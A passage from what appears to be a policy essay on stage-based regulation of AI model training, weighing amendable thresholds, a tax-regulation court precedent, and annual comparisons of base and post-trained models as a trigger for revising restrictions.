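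Regulators can amend a rule when developers adapt. The AI Act lets the European Commission change its compute threshold through delegated acts, which is quicker than passing a new law. But a court can invalidate a rule issued in haste, as happened earlier in the Tenth Circuit case. The US Treasury issued a regulation against Liberty Global's plan within months and applied it to the year in which the transaction took place. A district court found the regulation invalid because the Treasury had skipped the required public consultation. The government eventually won by relying on the general doctrine, which is a good reason to back a stage-based rule with a purpose clause.

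The case for a stage-based rule is strongest when the duty is light, such as reporting or an extra evaluation, because few developers would reorganise their training to avoid it and a mistaken classification does little harm. The case also holds for a temporary restriction meant to slow development, provided that officials can see the data from every stage and amend the rule before the next generation of models. It is weakest for a permanent ban on a valuable kind of training, because developers have a strong incentive to move the data to another stage and officials cannot undo what a model has already learned.

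Legislators could write that condition into the law by requiring the regulator to compare base models with their post-trained versions every year. In the tests by Qin and colleagues, the difference was 15 percentage points for the Qwen model and 36 for Xiaomi's. If the difference shrank to a few points, a restriction on post-training would have little effect, and the law could require the regulator to replace that restriction.
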